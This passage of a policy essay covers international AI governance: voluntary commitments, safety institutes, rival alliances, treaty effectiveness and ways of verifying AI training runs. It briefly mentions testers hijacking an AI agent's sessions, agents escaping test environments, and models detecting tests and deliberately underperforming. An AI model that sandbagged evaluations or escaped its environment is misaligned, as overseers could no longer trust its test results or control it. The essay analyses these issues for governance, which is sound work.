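Another study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), scored 16 companies on public evidence that they were keeping promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they did not describe in public, but a voluntary promise that nobody can check is of limited use to a government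 deciding whether it needs a law.

Companies have faced few consequences for falling short of their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nothing further came of the complaint. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, no government could make it keep that promise.

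The commitments have had more influence by shaping law. Companies had already tried out the format, so officials in California and Brussels had a model to copy, and developers could hardly call the requirement unworkable.

### The safety institutes' shared laboratory work

The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in 2023. An international network followed, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join. Members share methods and run joint tests, but they have no legal duties to each other and cannot stop the release of an AI system.

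In one exercise, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. An AI program that graded the answers also disagreed with human graders more in some languages. A developer that tests only in English could easily miss both problems. Few countries could have done this useful technical work alone, because few have evaluators who speak all ten languages.

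The institutes also produced one of the best documented cases of testing that changed a product. OpenAI said in September 2025 that US government testers had found a way to take over its ChatGPT agent and control a user's session remotely, and that it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The fixes count as outcomes, but they came from agreements between OpenAI and individual governments and might have happened without the network.

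Politics has also affected the institutes. In 2025 Britain changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continued. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American centre agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether this work will connect to the voluntary early-access scheme that President Trump set up in June, in which officials designate the models through a classified process. If the centre's own testing also became secret, the network's other members could learn less from it.

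### Two rival clubs

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States has founded Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supplies of minerals, chips and energy that AI needs.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty, which takes effect after three ratifications | Non-binding declaration |
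| Size | 29 signatories in July 2026; 38 founding members by November | 7 signatories in December 2025; 24 after the June 2026 summit |
| Main subject | Access to civilian AI, training, shared rules and standards | Supply chains and investment |
| Duties of members | Pay yearly contributions | None in law |
| Penalty for breaking rules on AI safety | No such rules yet | No such rules |

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, with Guterres present (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds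 Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify, so the agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

The law professor Magliveras (2026) has examined the agreement article by article. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build skills, and align their rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian uses. Every member sits on its Council, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 founding members ratified but only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes could carry a decision. Unlike in the Security Council, China would have no veto, but it would host the headquarters and probably hold a large share of the money and most of the technology that other members want.

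Members must pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and give at least a year's notice before leaving. None of the purposes and functions Magliveras describes would oblige China to test a frontier model or admit an inspector. He thinks the organisation could one day adopt binding rules, but it seems more likely to affect its members through standards. If 38 governments buy systems that follow the same Chinese-backed specifications, those specifications may shape their public services more than any declaration on human rights.

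China made its more concrete offers outside the treaty. The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Outsiders will be able to count the places and the warning systems, which they can't do for most AI commitments. But 5,000 places over five years is fewer than ten per country per year when divided among well over a hundred countries.

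Pax Silica began with the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington. Ten more signatories joined at the June summit, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the EU. The European Commission announced the EU's signature in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

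Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), calls the Pax Silica declaration non-binding. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* reports that signatories say they intend to invest together and keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI policy, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Pax Silica's best-known statement about AI rules is therefore that there should be fewer of them, which is unusual among the bodies here.

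The State Department plans to support Pax Silica with three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, Tanner and colleagues report. The first is for a project in Panama to verify where chips and minerals come from and move them through ports faster. Even the maximum total of $150 million is small compared with the cost of one advanced chip factory, which is more than $10 billion. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the group despite listing the usual criticisms, that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and odd in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

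The agreement's membership could matter more than its text. American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier AI, the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Taiwan, which manufactures most of the chips, endorsed the principles separately. If these governments agreed to allow advanced chips to be sold only to developers that met a safety standard, they could make it very hard for anyone else to build a frontier model. So far they have used their position in the supply chain for trade and for competition with China.

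### What Washington and Beijing told the public

The United States and China could do more about frontier AI between themselves than either group can. Their officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

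President Trump returned to the subject with Xi in 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes this as a narrow deal, but it could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a message from Washington might prevent retaliation.

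The new channel can work only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government has said publicly which events would count as AI incidents or how soon it would have to report them, and neither has yet described using the channel.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control at all times. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control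 of military SI* (2026) found no mention of such an agreement in any written statement from the talks.

These versions do not contradict each other outright, but they would lead to very different policies. A general wish to keep AI under human control would allow a drone to choose its own targets, as long as an officer had launched it and could call it back, while Bessent's version might not allow this. China's government has not confirmed his version in writing, so it could not fairly be accused of breaking it. The 2024 nuclear statement was much less ambitious, but each side could at least quote the other's text. So far, the talks have produced less than that on military AI and a little more on incidents.

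### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring both powers into a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Manchester Compact that Burnham proposed on 30 November would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for public benefit, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact has no text or signatories yet.

The G20 is a reasonable place to seek a deal. It includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, so a deal there would cover every country with a leading frontier developer, and far fewer governments would have to agree than at the UN. But its leaders normally decide by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. The American government could accept a statement about human control, because it endorsed something similar in Shenzhen. It would find independent checks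 harder to accept, and so would China if outsiders carried them out in Chinese laboratories.

Britain refused to sign the Paris statement over its lack of practical clarity, and that is a good standard for judging Britain's own proposal. A compact that required governments to report serious incidents to each other within a fixed number of days would meet it, while one that only repeated that humans must stay in control would not. The reporting requirement could also give the channel between the United States and China some of the definitions it lacks.

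### Do so many forums weaken the rules?

A government that dislikes one forum's rules can turn to another, a practice scholars call forum shopping. Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that powerful states benefit from having many narrow agreements because they can switch between them, while weaker states struggle to form lasting alliances in any one forum. American policy on AI fits this description fairly well. The administration rejects global governance at the UN, where it has one vote among 193, and gathers support for light regulation at summits it organises itself.

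It is less clear that the choice of forum weakened the rules. Without Pax Silica, the US government would still oppose binding rules at the UN, and it could still exempt itself from them by refusing to ratify. The number of forums may be more a result of disagreement than a cause.

States can also change forum to get stronger rules. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved their demands on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade talks, because they could punish violators under a trade agreement. States that wanted to ban landmines also changed forum. When many forums exist, governments that want more regulation can choose among them in the same way, provided that enough of them do so.

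Most countries have not settled in the least demanding forum either, and some have joined more than one. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement in July, three weeks after it joined Pax Silica. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty, which reflect very different ideas of what AI governance is for. Governments can do this because each membership requires so little of them. If WAICO began to require Chinese standards, or Pax Silica required its members to keep Chinese equipment out of their data centres, Kazakhstan might have to choose between them.

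Supporters of having many bodies say that nobody knows the right rules for AI yet, so different groups should try different ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) suggest in *Fragmentation and the Future* that a well-designed central organisation could be more efficient and make forum shopping harder, but that locking in a poor one early could be worse than having several. Changes in AI support their caution, because an organisation that states had designed in 2019 around biased algorithms would have been badly prepared for agents that escape their test environments.

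Some experiments have already succeeded. The OECD's definition spread to a treaty and an EU law, and the Seoul frameworks became a model for legislation. But trying many approaches is only useful if somebody compares the results. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe arrangements in which members agree on broad goals, try their own methods, report what happened and then revise the goals accordingly. AI governance has plenty of broad goals and different methods, but reporting is limited, and almost nobody revises a commitment because a review showed that it had failed.

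Incident reporting would be the easiest place to start. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting format with 29 items, covering matters such as the harm done, the people affected and the system involved. The United States and China now want to exchange warnings, Britain wants countries to disclose incidents, and California already collects reports from developers. They could all use one form while keeping their separate forums. If each records different facts, officials elsewhere won't be able to combine the four sets of records to find out whether agents are escaping more often.

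## What makes a treaty change behaviour, and could an AI treaty do it?

A shared form for AI incidents would help only if governments filled it in honestly. Treaties have a similar weakness, because a state can sign one and carry on as before. The broadest study of how often treaties work is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, titled after its main finding, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*.

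### What 224 studies found

Hoffman's team searched 11 databases for quantitative studies of what treaties between three or more countries had achieved. They went through 24,096 records and kept 224 studies, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

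Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. It found no measurable effect in the intended direction in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). It links two of the largest benefits, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 treaty that lowered import duties. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to more child labour and worse human rights practices, and found no improvement in health.

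The study also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. The Council of Europe's AI treaty looks weak by this standard, since it relies on governments' reports and national oversight bodies and has no penalties.

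Treaties from small negotiating forums also tended to do better than those from large ones, perhaps because negotiators in a large forum weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the date of signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that the contact between officials during negotiations, and the attention that comes with it, may matter more than the legal duty.

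### Reasons to doubt the review

As with environmental agreements, states tend to join treaties that suit them, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the treaty itself. Political scientists have debated this problem using an International Monetary Fund rule that limits members' restrictions on payments for trade. Jana von Stein argued that most states that accepted the rule were already likely to follow it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them after they join.

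The finding on children's rights is especially uncertain. Nearly every country joined that convention within about five years, so researchers had few non-members to compare with members. Human rights monitors have also become stricter over time, so a government that treats people as it did before may now get a worse score. Poirier and Hoffman offer a different explanation, that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

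Combining studies of torture, fish stocks and tariffs also requires a common unit. The team used Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives the same Z as an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10. The statistic measures how confident researchers can be that an effect is not zero, but not how large it is, so a treaty that prevented a single rare catastrophe would hardly show up.

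*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of articles in one journal, also finds that researchers define effectiveness differently, so a result can depend on whether they measured output, outcome or impact. Slow effects are even harder to measure, because new laws and equipment may take longer to put in place than the period a study covers. The larger effects at signature seem to count against the idea that treaties work slowly, but governments may sign just when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

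Even the result on enforcement may partly reflect which states join. Governments accept penalties most readily when they expect to comply, so a treaty with penalties may have members that were more likely to comply anyway. Adding penalties to an AI treaty could make it more effective, or it could keep out the states whose behaviour most needs to change.

Trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. One likely reason is that countries can answer a violation in kind. If one government raises its tariffs, others can raise theirs. Human rights treaties are different, because no government can usefully answer torture abroad by torturing people at home. A limit on frontier AI would resemble a trade deal in this respect, because each side could resume training if the other did. A treaty that protected welfare claimants from biased software would be closer to a human rights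 treaty. In the version of the two-state game where each country copies the other, the threat to resume training may be enough to enforce the limit, provided each can see what the other is doing.

### Counting uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the most developed system for checking what countries are doing with a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards. A government first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material and compare their findings with the government's accounts. They also seal containers and install cameras to detect whether anyone removes material between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy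 matters.

The IAEA says its staff made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 places in 2024, covering 190 states. How much they could conclude varied widely.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 92 |
| Items under special agreements stayed in peaceful use (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
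| Material at selected sites stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the rules allow (the five recognised nuclear powers) | 5 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The difference between the first two rows stems from inspections in Iraq. Inspectors visited the country's declared sites regularly in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The protocol is voluntary, and 31 of the states in the second row did not have it in force. For the other 61, the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

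In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb had American protection or found the cost too high. North Korea is a clearer test of safeguards. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. The checks had worked, but other governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

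Iran's case shows how a government can shut inspectors out. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no access to the damaged ones since. A year later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had lost track of material including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material at several Iranian facilities. In November, the only inspections reported for the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,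 its report says*, 2026).

In February 2026, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). Other governments may reject that argument, but they will have noticed that the attackers bombed sites Iran had declared. A state deciding whether to give an AI agency the addresses of its data centres might fear handing its enemies a list of targets.

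### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Much of their best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

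States then spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of its own defensive research. The subject stayed deadlocked until 2022, when the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including through verification.

The group had agreed most of its draft report by late August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). On verification, though, the delegates were still settling what future discussions might cover, and were far from arranging inspections. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The UN's *Session Program* (2026) schedules the group's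 tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December.

Yet biological weapons did not become widespread, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Other causes may have mattered at least as much. Generals found these weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States had given up its own in 1969, before there was a treaty. The convention probably strengthened a taboo among states that had little interest in such weapons, but it did not restrain the state that wanted them most.

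### Is AI more like uranium or anthrax?

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to produce and measurable in kilograms. Anthrax can be grown in large amounts from a tiny sample, using the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines. Nuclear inspectors can therefore measure a country's material, while a biological inspector may find only an ordinary-looking factory. Nuclear inspectors also have a legal right to visit, and their agency can report violators to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

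The treaty on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, suggests that inspections can work without a scarce ingredient to track. Inspectors visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and by 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks. But Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the agency that carries out these inspections, want governments to draw on this kind of experience. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point out that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

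Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of advanced chips that only a few factories in the world can make, so at this stage AI resembles uranium. A trained model is more like anthrax, because it is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy. An AI treaty is therefore most likely to work before a model leaves the data centre.

The nuclear system also has a gap that would matter more for AI. The five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites the agency may check, so it mainly monitors countries without the bomb. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have to check the leaders, the United States and China. New START is a better precedent because it let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

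### How inspectors could check AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking that chips are not carrying out large training runs. Inspectors would first rule out equipment that could not support such a run, such as home computers, and then check the rest. A treaty that banned dangerous AI directly would be ideal, but according to the paper, nobody understands the dangers well enough to write that rule.

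Verifying an AI treaty would start with the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and inspecting the factories that make them. Inspectors could then check the chips in declared data centres against those that left the factory. If a company bought 50,000 chips and its sites held only 40,000, it would have to account for the other 10,000. Tamper-evident seals like those on nuclear containers would show if anyone had opened the equipment between visits.

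Next, the developer would declare what the chips had been doing. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second and in practice managing 40 percent of that. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the site could carry out

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

If the developer declared work that used only 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of the site's capacity would be unexplained. To check whether the chips had been idle, inspectors would compare the declaration with the site's electricity use, since busy chips draw much more power.

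A developer could still lie about what kind of work it did. Inspectors could check its declaration if it saved copies of the model at regular points during training and gave them digital fingerprints of each copy, the data and the code. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them. Later, the inspectors would pick some stretches of training at random and have a trusted computer repeat them. If the declaration is true, repeating a stretch from one saved copy should produce something very close to the next.

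Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample. Suppose the developer has faked 5 percent of the stretches, and a fake always fails the test. If inspectors repeat 60 stretches chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60). In practice, fakes would be harder to spot, because a developer could design data and code to pass the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems.

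Finally, inspectors could check the results of safety tests. If a treaty required every frontier model to pass a test showing that it would not help people make biological weapons, inspectors would run the test on a sealed computer that both sides had examined and that released only the result. They would also check that the model's digital fingerprint matched that of the version the company was selling, since the company could otherwise test a safe model and release a different one. Even then, a capable model might detect the test and perform below its ability, as the Scientific Panel has warned.

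Those checks cover declared work, so states would also need to find secret data centres and hidden uses of known ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | States may not trust the chip's maker |
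| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind, including secret sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
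| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a developer's account | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence agencies | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Hard to share as proof with other countries |

States could use the last three fairly soon, and Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal. The technical methods are less ready. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could evade the devices until engineers make substantial progress. States also wouldn't easily trust each other's hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold in China contained a hidden back door, which the company denied.

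A government might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating that refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside a site they couldn't enter, but other states would still have to decide how to respond.

### What would make cheating easier

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been falling by almost two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips three months to train today would take about 150 chips for the same three months four years from now. A treaty could lower its compute threshold every year, but inspectors would then have to cover far more data centres and eventually ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues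 limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Such checks might work for several years, which could be long enough for safety research to make a difference, but not indefinitely.

A limit on training also misses improvements made afterwards. A company can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each question. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how companies use their most capable models as well as how they train them. Monitoring use is harder, because data centres run models for millions of customers whose conversations are private.

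Inspectors could look for open-weight models in large data centres, but not on the computer of a criminal who downloaded one. A treaty could deal with this only by requiring tests before a model is published. Countries and companies that depend on open models would resist such a rule, especially if officials from richer countries ran the tests.

The largest projects are harder to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs about 140 megawatts, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. As compute needs fall, a violator can use a smaller building. Companies have already sold millions of chips without recording where each one went, so the first count of chips would be incomplete.

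Commercial and military secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. A model's files can be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who copied them could hand a rival years of work. American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on its government, so the fear has some basis. Fingerprints and sealed computers would reduce the danger, but each government would need to be sure that the other could not misuse the equipment.

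Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power. If a device can shut down chips as well as monitor them, whoever controls it could cut off a rival or a critic. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also say that if the United States could check how foreign buyers use its chips, it might need fewer blanket export bans and American companies could sell more, which might interest both Washington and Beijing.

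### Four designs for an international body

Most proposals for new AI institutions borrow from an existing one.

| Design | What it would do | What it needs most | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Check declared and suspected data centres | Access to American and Chinese sites | IAEA |
| Certification body | Audit countries' AI regulation | Importers and chip exporters willing to refuse trade | UN aviation agency |
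| Joint laboratory | Develop or study advanced AI for its members | Money, chips and leading researchers | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Incident body | Collect and share reports of serious failures | A common definition and protection for secrets | Nuclear accident notification |

The proposal for an inspection agency has the best-known supporters. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres said he was favourable to the idea. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed him called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The Trump administration objects in principle to global control of AI. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that such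 an agency was unlikely because states would struggle to control the technology's spread. He is right about finished models, but his argument is weaker for large training runs, which still depend on scarce chips.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed the certification body. It would audit governments instead of companies, checking whether each country's regulator enforces common minimum standards. Members would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling chips to those countries. These trade restrictions are the kind of penalty that Hoffman's team found in more effective treaties. Each government could keep its own inspectors and legal system, which would make the plan easier to accept than one that sent foreign inspectors into private laboratories.

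Some evidence suggests that such pressure works. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, lists countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries more cautiously. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against financing terrorism. But most of them were small or middle-sized economies that needed foreign banks. Few countries could afford to stop buying American software or Chinese electronics, so the plan would work best against the countries that matter least for frontier AI. Trade penalties helped the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but customs officers would find it harder to learn which AI model helped to design a product than to test a refrigerator for a banned gas. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

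Supporters of a joint laboratory hope that countries will race less if they share the results. A modest version would study safety and let poorer countries use its computers. The European Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for its own plans to pool European computing power. The most ambitious version would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Critics object that this would put enormous power in one institution and give thieves a single target. Such a laboratory would also need an inspection agency to make sure nobody else was training such models. The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The companies now leading in AI would have to give up far more than European physicists did when they founded CERN.

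An incident body would require the least of governments, and nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By September states had adopted a convention that requires them to notify each other of accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and it took effect the next month. All four outside speakers at the Security Council's AI meeting wanted better information about incidents. Companies may object that reports will bring lawsuits or reveal weaknesses to attackers, so the body would need to keep some details confidential.

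Hoffman's team found no link between transparency duties and better results, which is a reason not to expect too much from reports. But many of these duties require governments to describe their own failings, and other governments can do little with the reports except criticise. A report about an escaped AI agent could let another country block the same attack that day, so governments would have a practical reason to read such reports and to send their own.

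The United States and China could test the harder methods before negotiating a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment. Each country could open one ordinary data centre with no secret models, let the other's engineers install power meters, and run a few undeclared jobs to see whether those engineers noticed.

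## Does an AI agreement need nearly every country?

The United States and China could test inspections on each other without consulting other countries, and they might one day agree on a limit for frontier AI in the same way. The other 191 UN members would be affected without having a say. Some people object that this would be unfair, and others that it wouldn't work. The evidence for these two objections differs.

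### Who has been left out so far

The usual evidence that countries are excluded from AI governance is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The count covers seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. The G7 countries were party to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none.

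| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The choice of initiatives explains part of this. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only seven countries could have a full score. The experts also left out UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024, which nearly every country supported. The count therefore measures absence from groups of mostly rich countries. Still, the talks on the Council of Europe's treaty show a similar pattern. Eleven countries from outside the organisation helped to negotiate the treaty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Five of them were Latin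 American, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

The figure of 118 has not changed since 2024, but Camelli and de Mooij still quoted it as current in January 2026, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) did the same in November. The newest of the seven initiatives it covers dates from May 2024. Since then, the New Delhi declaration alone has gained 91 signatories, 89 of them countries and two of them organisations, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). Only 75 countries were in any of the earlier seven initiatives, so at least 14 of the countries that signed must be newcomers. A fresh count would therefore be lower than 118, but the New Delhi declaration requires so little that signing it gives a government hardly any more influence over AI.

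### Four reasons to include everyone

People should have some say in rules that affect them. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", according to Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). This principle would be a good reason to include Barbados even if doing so didn't affect how well the rules worked, but it supports a right to be heard more strongly than a right to block an agreement. Governments also represent people imperfectly. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so inhabitants have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and some of the governments voting use AI to watch their own citizens.

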